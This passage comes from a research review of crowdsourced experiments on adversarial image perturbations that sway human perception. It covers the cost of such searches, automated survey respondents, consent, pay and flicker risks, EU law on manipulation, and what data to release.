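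| Salamati and colleagues | Direct | Three colour factors, or every pixel | 3 to 180 selections per picture | A network |
| Yuan and colleagues | Indirect | Every pixel | Responses of 22 neurons to about 1,000 pictures | Monkeys' neurons and people |
| Wei and colleagues | Indirect | Digits from a diffusion model | 116,715 group answers, then about 500 per person | Individuals, in pairs |

An indirect search makes better use of each answer. Once researchers have trained a surrogate, they can attack any number of pictures without asking people again until the final test. In a direct search, the answers that improve one picture of an elephant do little to help with the next, unless the search finds a pattern that works on many pictures. An indirect search can also change every pixel, since the computer calculates the gradient.

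The surrogate may not represent everything people respond to. Yuan and colleagues' model could only reweight features that a ResNet-101 had already learned, so it could not capture anything people rely on that those features leave out. Wei and colleagues retrained their networks on people's answers, which allows new features to develop, but the networks could learn only about the kinds of picture that participants had judged.

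A direct search needs no model of the observer, so it could find a weakness that no existing network shares. This is its main attraction for learning how human vision differs from machine vision. In practice, the search space has to be small, which brings back some of the limits of using a model. A chain that moves through a generator's pictures can reach only images the generator can produce, and a search over twenty chosen patterns is limited to those twenty.

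None of the studies in the table used a crowd's answers to search directly for small perturbations that mislead people. The studies by Peterson and colleagues and by Harrison and colleagues searched directly with a crowd's answers, but had no original picture to preserve. Salamati and colleagues started with an original picture, but targeted a network. Yuan and colleagues misled people with altered pictures, but found them using a model of a monkey's neurons.

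The most practical design would probably combine the two routes. Researchers could compute a few perturbations for the elephant on adversarially trained networks, since such perturbations already influence people strongly, and then use a crowd's answers to decide how to mix them within the budget. If this mixture moved new observers towards "clock" more than any of the original perturbations did, or more than a mixture optimized on the networks, the crowd's answers would have added information missing from the networks.

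## How many answers a crowdsourced search needs and what they cost

One answer from a crowd worker costs a cent or two. A search is expensive because it must repeatedly measure weak effects, each of which takes many answers to detect. In the paired experiments with perturbations of 2 levels, for example, people chose the predicted picture only 52% of the time.

### The price of one comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether one version of the elephant picture looks more clock-like than another. If the two versions are equally good, each should get half the votes. The number of independent answers needed to detect a true share p is about

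n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because p − 0.5 is squared, halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

The cost of each answer depends on how fast people work and how much they are paid. Participants in Peterson and colleagues' study made 64 choices in about five minutes, or 4.7 seconds each. Veerabadran and colleagues paid $8 to $15 an hour.

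| True share choosing the predicted picture | Answers needed | Working time | Cost before platform fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26 hours | $200–$380 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6.4 hours | $51–$96 |
| 55% | 780 | 1 hour | $8–$15 |
| 60% | 195 | 15 minutes | $2–$4 |

A thousand comparisons at the 52% level would therefore cost about $50,000 to $100,000. The total would be higher because participants are also paid for time spent on practice and checks. In the main experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, only 100 of the 130 trials in a session tested the pictures of interest.

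The formula also assumes every answer is independent, but answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between any two of that person's answers is r, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 96 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.01, the required number almost doubles.

A comparison of two particular pictures needs about 4,900 people, because asking one person about the same pair 4,900 times would be useless. Each person can judge 64 different pairs in a session, so a thousand comparisons take about 77,000 sessions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that Prolific, an online platform that recruits research participants, had about 168,000 active workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Nearly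 half of those workers would have to take part to complete the thousand comparisons.

The published 52% cost much less to obtain because it is an average over many pictures. Experiment 4 had 389 participants with 96 real trials each. If those trials were split evenly among the four budgets, the 2-level budget received about 9,300 answers, enough to detect the average bias. But the experiment's correlation with a network covers 1,536 picture pairs, or about 24 answers per pair. The standard error for a single pair is then about 10 percentage points, which is too large to identify which pictures work. This noise may also partly explain why people's preferences correlate only weakly with the network's.

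### Why a blind search over pixels fails

If people's responses added up like the weighted-sum classifier's, a random perturbation would have about 1/388 of the effect of the best one. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so measuring the random perturbation would take about 150,000 times as many. If people make the predicted choice 52% of the time with the best perturbation, researchers would need roughly 740 million answers, costing $8 million to $14 million, to learn only whether to add or subtract that one random pattern.

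A complete search needs even more answers. If it uses k separate patterns that contribute equally to the best mixture, each pattern alone has 1/√k of the mixture's effect, so it needs k times as many answers as the mixture. Because the search must test all k patterns, the total grows with k².

| Patterns to test | Answers if the best mixture gives 52% | Answers if the best mixture gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
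| 1 | 4,900 ($51–$96) | 195 ($2–$4) |
| 10 | 490,000 ($5,100–$9,600) | 19,500 ($200–$380) |
| 20 | 2 million ($20,000–$38,000) | 78,000 ($810–$1,500) |
| 150,528, one for each pixel value | 110 trillion ($1.2–$2.2 trillion) | 4.4 trillion ($46–$86 billion) |

A search can still work with some mistakes, which makes the smaller cases cheaper. If the researchers accept an 84% chance of getting each pattern's sign right, they need only about an eighth as many answers, and the resulting mixture should keep about two-thirds of the full effect. Twenty patterns at the 60% level would then take about 10,000 answers and cost $100 to $190.

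These totals are rough because human vision isn't linear. It also discards much of a picture's fine detail, which reduces the number of dimensions that matter. But even if only a 32 × 32 grid of grey blocks mattered, measuring one random pattern at the 52% level would take five million answers. Gaziv and colleagues found a similar contrast between random noise and equally large perturbations from an adversarially trained network.

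A surrogate removes the need for most of these answers by supplying a direction to test, even if that direction is far from perfect. If its gradient has a cosine of c with the best direction for people, measuring its effect takes 1/c² times as many answers as measuring the effect of the best direction. At a cosine of 0.1, that is 100 times as many answers, which is still about 1,500 times fewer than a random pattern requires.

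The computing costs little compared with the workers' answers. Gaziv and colleagues report making 100 altered pictures in under five minutes on one A100, a graphics processor used in data centres. That is under three seconds per picture, less time than a worker takes to give one answer. Adversarially training a network took them about eight days on four of these processors, but a network needs training only once.

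Restricting the search to a few dimensions also reduces the number of answers needed, but it misses anything outside those dimensions. Using earlier answers to choose the next question helps too. Peterson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that comparisons of unrelated random pictures may need at least ten times as many answers as their own experiment collected, even though a generative network had already removed most of the meaningless variation.

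### False hits and retesting

A search that tries many pictures will find some that seem to work by luck. Suppose researchers make 1,000 altered pictures that have no effect at all, and 20 people compare each with a control. The chance that a given picture wins at least 16 of its 20 votes is

[C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6%,

so about six pictures will appear to sway 80% of people or more.

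If ten of the 1,000 pictures do have an effect and people choose them 60% of the time, each has only a 5% chance of winning 16 votes. The list of winners would then contain about six useless pictures and, on average, half a useful one. This screening is better at finding strong effects, since a picture that people choose 80% of the time has a 63% chance of making the list.

Researchers can cheaply check which winners have a real effect by showing them to new observers. The 20,000 screening answers would cost about $210 to $390, and showing six winners to 195 new people each would add $12 to $23. The retest has to exclude the original votes, because the researchers chose those pictures for their unusually high votes. A picture with no real effect then has about a 2.5% chance of passing again in the predicted direction. There is some reason to expect real winners to pass, since Veerabadran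 and colleagues found pictures that influenced separate groups of participants, though to varying degrees.

In a step-by-step search, luck affects every decision. If people prefer a new version of the elephant 52% of the time, a majority of 21 voters will favour it only 57% of the time. The search would discard 43% of such improvements and accept 43% of equally small changes that make the picture worse. Because it keeps only the winner of each vote, its records would show an unbroken series of wins despite these mistakes.

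The acceptance rate can also be a misleading measure of progress. In the larger experiment by Peterson and colleagues, workers accepted about half of the proposed pictures, which is close to the usual goal for such chains, but they would also have accepted about half by tossing a coin on every trial. The researchers got better evidence that the chains worked by using the results to classify real photographs.

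### Screens, timing and inattention

Crowd workers use their own screens and sit at whatever distance they like. A picture 6.4 cm wide covers about 6 degrees of the visual field from 61 cm away, but about 9 degrees from 40 cm and less than 5 from 80 cm. Veerabadran and colleagues required participants to use a computer instead of a phone. They also designed their perturbations to keep working after rotations of up to 30 degrees, shrinking to half size, and shifts of up to a quarter of the picture's width.

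Brief exposures are difficult to control in a web browser. Many screens redraw 60 times a second, so they can show a picture only for multiples of about 17 milliseconds. An error of one redraw changes a 63-millisecond exposure by about a quarter, but a 200-millisecond exposure by 8%. Tasks without a time limit avoid this problem.

Catch trials remove people who aren't looking. Someone guessing throughout the paired experiments has a 0.4% chance of getting all eight catch trials right and a 3.5% chance of making at most one mistake. But a strict rule also removes careful people. If attentive people press the wrong key on 2% of trials, ending the session after one failed catch trial would exclude about 15% of them, while ending it after two would exclude only 1%. The looser rule, which Veerabadran and colleagues used in Experiment 4, therefore seems better.

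Lapse correction, which adjusts the results for random answers, recovers the size of an effect but not the information lost to those answers. If people answer a fraction γ of trials at random, the measured bias shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ and the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². A lapse rate of 10% raises the cost by 23%, and a rate of 30% about doubles it. Estimates of one person's lapse rate are coarse. Gaziv and colleagues used ten shape trials per session, so a single mistake raises the estimate by about 11 percentage points.

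### Choosing the answer format

How much researchers learn from each answer depends on the question's format. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six formats by testing them on 360 online participants, who judged either text summaries or colour changes to images. The formats included rating one item, choosing between two, and rating or ranking several. All had an "I don't know" button.

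Each format has a weakness in a long search. People's ratings can drift, so a "7" late in the session may not mean the same as a "7" at the start. Choices between two items avoid a fixed scale, but each one gives little information, and people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ranking several items gives more information per question but demands more effort. Ou and colleagues recommend showing several items and letting people rank them with gaps of different sizes.

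That advice suits differences people can see. It works poorly for very small perturbations, because participants in the paired experiments typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Many would probably have pressed an "I don't know" button if they had been given one, and without their answers the 52% bias might have disappeared. A forced choice keeps this weak evidence, and a separate confidence rating after each choice would still let people express doubt.

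The final test, however, has to show whether someone has made a mistake, so it should use single pictures and offer the wider choice of answers proposed earlier, including "both" and "neither".

Faster answers can reduce the cost, but only for some questions. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), Krishna, Gordon and colleagues showed workers a stream of pictures at 100 milliseconds each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. A program then corrected for their delayed reactions. Five workers using this method matched the 97% precision of three workers who took 1.7 seconds per picture, in a tenth of the total working time. The method works for clear targets, but it would be much less useful for a picture of an omelette that looks very slightly more like a clock, because no one would press the key.

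The same chapter describes a test that adjusts how long people see computer-generated pictures to find the exposure time at which the pictures look real. Researchers could adapt it to measure how long people need to look at an altered picture of an elephant before they stop answering "clock".

### How common automated respondents are

All of these calculations assume that people give the answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys by itself and evades standard quality checks. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even small models may be enough. It tested AI agents, which are programs that operate a web page on their own, using three freely available language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The test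 survey included four choices between two pictures and an attention check that used images. The agents usually finished the survey, and when they did, they always passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page.

Panda and colleagues found that agents could solve attention checks by reading descriptive labels in the web page's code, so these agents didn't necessarily recognise the pictures. An experiment with altered images should give its files random names, because a name like "elephant-to-clock" would reveal the predicted answer even to a program that can't process images.

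The evidence conflicts on how common such agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, stresses that a working agent doesn't prove widespread use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon's team flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests older scripts more than modern AI agents.

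In a test, the detection tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Prolific developed the tool and funded the study, and Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include Gordon and a former adviser to Prolific, argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Failing such a test doesn't prove that a participant was a program, and people at home may fail more often than people under supervision. Still, these results are too far above Gordon's to treat 1% as a safe upper limit.

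Response times haven't settled whether bots are answering online studies. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that unusual timing patterns in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their evidence was insufficient but maintained that the threat to such studies was real.

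Real workers can also ask a chatbot for help. Sehgal and colleagues linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records and found that they had used ChatGPT for 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. About half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, so workers had little financial reason to stop. The study had no data on other AI services, which many of the participants also used.

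Other estimates are far higher, but they mostly concern written answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same short survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms and suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes signs of AI use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. Workers have less reason to consult a chatbot in a picture task, because uploading two pictures takes longer than choosing between them, so programs that complete the whole task are the greater concern.

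### When the bots agree with the hypothesis

In many studies, automated respondents add noise or a bias unrelated to the hypothesis. In a test of whether network-made pictures sway people, they could produce exactly the predicted result. A network outside the ensemble chose the predicted picture 85.3% of the time at 2 levels. Suppose a fraction a of the respondents are programs that choose in the same way, while real people are completely unaffected. The average is then

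0.853a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 + 0.353a.

Setting this equal to 0.52 gives a ≈ 0.057. If about 6% of respondents, or 22 out of 389, were automated, that would be enough to produce a 52% average even if no person was influenced.

The exact share depends on how strongly the perturbations affect modern AI agents, which may use models that respond differently from the network in that experiment. If the agents chose the predicted picture 70% of the time, they would have to make up 10% of the sample, and at 60% they would have to make up 20%. A 1% share at the original rate would raise the average only to 50.35%.

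This risk applies to new studies. Nothing in the published results suggests that programs produced the earlier 52%, and the 2018 laboratory experiment found a bias in people who were physically present, although its perturbations were much larger.

The usual safeguards do little against this problem. An image classifier can easily distinguish an unaltered dog from a cat, so it would pass the catch trials and receive an estimated lapse rate near zero. The reversible question in Experiment 4 doesn't help, because a network should favour the elephant version when the question is about elephants and the clock version when it is about clocks. Its bias would also grow with the perturbation budget, as the human effect did.

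The spread of scores across participants is more informative. Suppose each of 389 participants answers 24 questions at 2 levels. If everyone makes the predicted choice 52% of the time, about two people should make it 19 or more times. If 22 participants are programs that make it 85.3% of the time and the rest are guessing, about 20 participants should reach that score. Veerabadran and colleagues have published their participants' responses, so other researchers can run this check on them.

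A few trials could also use patterns that networks recognise but people can't, such as the coloured static on which Dujmović and colleagues found that people performed at chance. A participant who reliably names these patterns may be using a network and should be checked. Failing to name them is only weak evidence that a participant is human, because a network may not recognise static made for a different one.

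Checks that use movement may work better for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says that since February 2026 the company's bot checks have covered every question in a study, and that they were 100% accurate in internal tests. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and agents are likely to improve.

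Researchers can also recruit in two stages. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend a broad first study and then a main study limited to participants who gave high-quality data in the first. In a study of altered pictures, the first stage must not reward agreement with a network, or it would select the respondents the researchers want to exclude.

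Automated answers would do more damage in a search than in a single test, because each round builds on the last. Programs whose answers resemble those of networks would push the search towards pictures that networks recognise, and the researchers would mistake the result for a finding about people. The surest protection is to repeat the final test in a laboratory. To estimate an average over many finished pictures, 51 people answering 96 questions each would provide about 4,900 answers. Roughly doubling the number of people would allow for the similarity between one person's answers.

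## Consent, pay and misuse in crowdsourced experiments

Someone who spends ten minutes choosing between altered pictures of an elephant risks little beyond boredom and low pay, but the pictures the study produces could later reach people who never agreed to see them. An ethics board normally judges only the risk to participants. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, a board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the results, so ethics approval is not evidence that a misleading image is safe to publish.

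### Consent without spoiling the test

Informed consent means that people know what they are agreeing to before they start. But telling them everything would ruin many of these experiments, because a participant who knew that a computer had altered the left-hand picture towards "clock" would look for a clock in it.

Researchers can still be open about most of the study. They might tell participants, "A computer has altered both pictures in ways that may influence your answers. We will explain how at the end." In a paired comparison, this reveals little because participants still don't know which perturbation is in which picture.

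The US Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults from most of its requirements, under certain conditions. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) defines these as brief, harmless and painless procedures that are not physically invasive and are unlikely to have lasting ill effects. The researcher must also have no reason to expect that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. The version of the rule published by the Social Security Administration lists online games and puzzles solved under various noise conditions as examples. Choosing between two altered images of omelettes is a similar task.

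A study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose qualifies for the exemption only if they agree beforehand to be kept unaware or misled. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, reasons in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that a board's review would add little protection, because the risk is low and the advance agreement respects people's autonomy. In an example from UC Santa Barbara's guidance, customers in a study of two tipping policies learn in advance that the study involves deception and that the researchers will reveal some aspects only at the end.

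A study that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still go to an ethics board. The board may allow incomplete disclosure if the risk is minimal, full disclosure would make the research impracticable, and participants' rights and welfare don't suffer. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations and tests.

UNC Charlotte also limits what researchers may hold back. The omission must be unlikely to affect people's willingness to take part, and it must not conceal risks or mislead anyone about something upsetting. Hiding which omelette contains the "clock" perturbation easily meets these conditions, but hiding the purpose of a crowdsourced search probably doesn't. Workers in such a search help to build images meant to mislead other people, and some would refuse if they knew. The consent form should state that purpose even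 if it leaves out the details.

Debriefing gives participants the information that the consent form left out. After the last trial, participants could see the original elephant beside the altered one, learn which answer the researchers had predicted, and decide whether to withdraw their data. People at home may close the window early, so researchers should also send the explanation through the platform, including to anyone removed by a failed catch trial. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a guide to crowd tests of altered images, lists communication between participants as a hazard of online research. If early participants might tip off later ones, researchers can delay the full explanation until data collection ends.

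Withdrawing data is harder in a search, because deleting a worker's answers after they have moved a chain to a new picture doesn't undo the steps that followed. Researchers would have to explain this beforehand or restart the chain from an earlier point. Networks fitted to one person need even more care, because researchers can use them to steer that person's answers, as Wei and colleagues did. Consent should cover how long the researchers keep such a network and who may use it.

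Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit in 2024 and 2025 without users' consent. They used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts had invented histories, including one that posed as a rape survivor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and a university ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow those rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Crowd workers who accept a picture task at least know that it is a study, whereas the forum's users learned of the experiment only in April 2025, after it had ended.

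### When the US rules don't apply

The Common Rule applies to research that federal departments and agencies conduct or support (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), so it usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own study of crowd workers. However, federal funding can bring a company's study under the rule, and Maryland applies the federal standards to research with people, whoever funds it. Many universities also review all such research. Journals commonly ask about ethics review, so company researchers who want to publish have a reason to seek it.

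Gaziv and colleagues received funding from the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, both of which follow the Common Rule. An ethics board approved their protocol, which they describe as carrying no more than minimal risk. Veerabadran and colleagues did their work at Google. They report informed consent for the laboratory experiment but don't name an ethics board in the main text of their paper, so readers can't tell from it who, if anyone, reviewed the work.

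Company research needs the same safeguards because the participants face the same risks. A company could follow the Common Rule voluntarily and pay an independent board to review its plans.

### Flicker and disturbing pictures

The 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues followed each photograph with masks that changed 50 times a second. Rapid flicker can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which affects roughly one person in 4,000. A study with 4,900 participants, the number needed to compare two pictures at the 52% level, would on average include about one person with the condition. In a laboratory, the experimenter can ask about epilepsy and stop the session if someone feels unwell, but online a warning may be the only protection.

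The international guidelines on web accessibility advise against more than three flashes in any second, unless the flashes are small or faint. Very fine random patterns are also exempt, so the risk from masks depends on the size of their squares. The paired experiments avoided flashing by leaving still pictures on the screen. Showing ten pictures a second, one of the cheaper ways to collect answers, would reintroduce the risk.

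Disturbing pictures are a greater concern in a search than in a test of finished images, which researchers can inspect in advance. A search that stays within a small budget around an elephant photograph will keep producing elephants, but one that moves freely through a generative network's pictures might produce injured bodies or sexual images that nobody planned. If one proposal in 1,000 were disturbing, a search with 41,600 choices, like the larger one by Peterson and colleagues, would show about 42 such pictures. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave about two. If a worker chose one of these by mistake, it would become the current picture and the next worker would see it too.

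A "skip" button would help if the program treated a skip as a rejection and removed the picture from the chain. Workers also need an accurate warning. Fazlija and colleagues labelled their study on the recruitment platform as possibly containing explicit or disturbing content, but told participants in the consent form that it carried no risks beyond those of normal computer use. The label was useful, and the consent form should have included the same warning.

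### Who gets paid

Gaziv and colleagues paid participants for all the time they spent, including recruitment, so participants could stop whenever they liked without losing pay they had already earned. Fazlija and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw without penalty, but promised payment only for completing the study. A worker who left after 15 of the 18 minutes could lose the whole fee, which is effectively a penalty.

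They treated people who failed checks more generously. Participants who finished received £2.70, based on Prolific's recommended rate of £9 an hour. Those who failed a colour-vision test received £0.10, those who misunderstood the task £0.90, and those who failed attention checks £1.73. Across the six experiments, 246 people failed a check and 346 completed the study. The £1.73 covered only the 11.5 minutes of the main task, though, not the preliminary checks that these workers had already passed.

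A fixed fee can also work out to less than the advertised hourly rate if the task takes longer than planned. In two of those experiments, participants took about 23 minutes on average instead of 18, so the £2.70 fee came to roughly £7 an hour. Prolific's minimum in 2025 was £6, or $8, an hour. Even the recommended £9 was below the British minimum wage for employees aged 21 and over, which rose to £12.21 that April. Minimum-wage law generally doesn't cover crowd workers because platforms treat them as self-employed. Amazon Mechanical Turk sets no hourly minimum and lets the people who post tasks reject work without paying for it.

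Veerabadran and colleagues don't say whether people whose sessions ended after failed catch trials received any payment. Dujmović and colleagues paid people "upon successful completion". They also recruited only workers with a platform rating above 90, so a worker whose submission is rejected can lose the fee and also be shut out of later studies if their rating falls.

Researchers can exclude someone's answers and still pay them. A strict catch-trial rule might remove 15% of attentive people for a single slip. If they left halfway through on average, paying them for their time would add only about 9% to the wage bill. Zhou and Firestone dropped 205 of their 1,800 participants for incomplete data or very fast answers, and every result remained reliable when the fast responders were put back. This suggests that careless answers are often a small enough problem for researchers to be lenient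 about pay. Automated respondents are a reason for caution, but researchers should have stronger evidence than one wrong key press before refusing payment.

### Small effects on many people

Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could exploit people's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations to bias their perception or choices in everyday settings. The effect on any one person might be weak, but a computer can produce perturbations automatically and aim them at a chosen category, so the effect across a population might be reliable. The researchers compare this with priming, in which something people have seen influences their later behaviour without their knowing why. Several well-known priming results have failed to replicate, which makes the comparison less alarming.

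Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers on that study, writes in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023) that the targeted manipulation of people is one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He argues that social media already holds his attention for hours just by rearranging existing posts, so video, sound and text generated for one person's brain could be far more powerful. He takes the bias of two or three percentage points as a hint that the strong control possible over networks may partly carry over to people, and warns of "manipulative superstimuli".

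The experiment only weakly supports that fear, because a small bias between two images of omelettes is little evidence of how much larger anyone could make it. Personalised video could also be manipulative even if pixel perturbations produced no bias.

The size of the bias in ordinary life is also uncertain. If a million shoppers chose between two products, and a perturbation in one photograph shifted their choices by two percentage points, 20,000 sales would move. But the experiments measured people who had almost no other reason to prefer either picture. If only 5% of shoppers were that undecided, the number would fall to 1,000. Websites also compress the pictures they display, which can weaken a perturbation.

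It is unclear whether making a politician's photograph slightly more cat-like would win or lose votes. Veerabadran and colleagues say it remains an open question whether an attack could change impressions such as trustworthiness. Harrison and colleagues produced faces that people rated as trustworthy, but they changed the whole face to do it. For now, choosing an unflattering photograph would be a more effective way for a campaign to make an opponent look untrustworthy.

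The cost of human answers protects less against misuse than it seems to, because a large website already records which pictures its visitors click without paying them. Many companies compare versions of an advertisement this way. The two million or so answers needed to test 20 patterns at the 52% level would be expensive for a laboratory, but a busy site could collect them, and its visitors might never know that their clicks were guiding a search.

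Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent. They call for defences and for uses that people agree to, such as faster visual learning. Elsayed and Mozer argue that measuring how perturbations affect people can help researchers align computer vision with human vision, and that it shows how a technology affects its users as well as other machines.

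This argument is strongest for tests of images made with existing networks. Anyone can already make those images, so the public learns more from a careful measurement than an attacker does. A crowdsourced search is harder to defend, because a successful one creates new misleading images. Researchers could reduce the risk by searching for harmless confusions, such as elephants and clocks, and avoiding faces, medicines and road signs. They could also test defences on the same images, for example by measuring how much compression or slight blurring removes the effect.

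### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI. The ban covers selling, deploying or using an AI system that employs subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Several further conditions must hold:

- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
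- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A perturbation of 2 levels could plausibly count as subliminal, since people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Swaying a choice between omelettes or brands of soda would still not cause significant harm, but pushing people towards ruinous loans might. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on health and finances, and includes harm that builds up over time.

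The ban is harder to apply to the case that worries Veerabadran and colleagues, in which a perturbation changes a few decisions among millions. It is unclear whether a two-point bias "appreciably" impairs anyone's ability to decide. No one could identify the people it had swayed, so an investigator might have to rely on statistics from the whole population. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, a company could break it without intending to manipulate anyone. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

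The Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exclusion would probably cover a university's search with consenting workers, but a company that tried the resulting images on its customers could not rely on it.

### What to release

Researchers in this field have usually published everything from their experiments. Zhou and Firestone released their data, code and materials, and Dujmović and colleagues released their data, scripts and images. Gaziv and colleagues published their code, and Fazlija and colleagues published about 7,000 altered images with more than 34,000 human ratings. If a search found small perturbations that mislead people, researchers should be more selective about what they publish.

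| What researchers release | What it lets others do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average results | Judge the size of the effect | Very little |
| Each person's answers | Reanalyse the data and look for automated respondents | Exposure of workers if their platform IDs remain |
| Finished images | Repeat the test on new people | Reuse of those particular images |
| Code for the search | Check the method and run new searches | New targets, though each search still needs people |
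| A surrogate trained on people's answers | Test and improve the model | Attacks on any picture without asking anyone |

Publishing only average results would be the safest option but the least useful, because nobody could check whether a few programs had produced the effect. Publishing each person's answers with the IDs removed solves much of this problem at little risk, as long as the consent form mentions it. Fazlija and colleagues promised participants that they would report answers only at group level. That promise fits poorly with publishing the data needed to rerun their main statistical test, which requires knowing which ratings came from the same person.

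As a compromise between publishing material and withholding it, researchers can share it only with people who explain their plans and agree to conditions. Restricting access this way slows independent checks and requires someone to decide who qualifies, so it makes little sense for weak perturbations made with public networks. It makes most sense for a surrogate model that predicts people's mistakes well, because attackers could use the model on any photograph.
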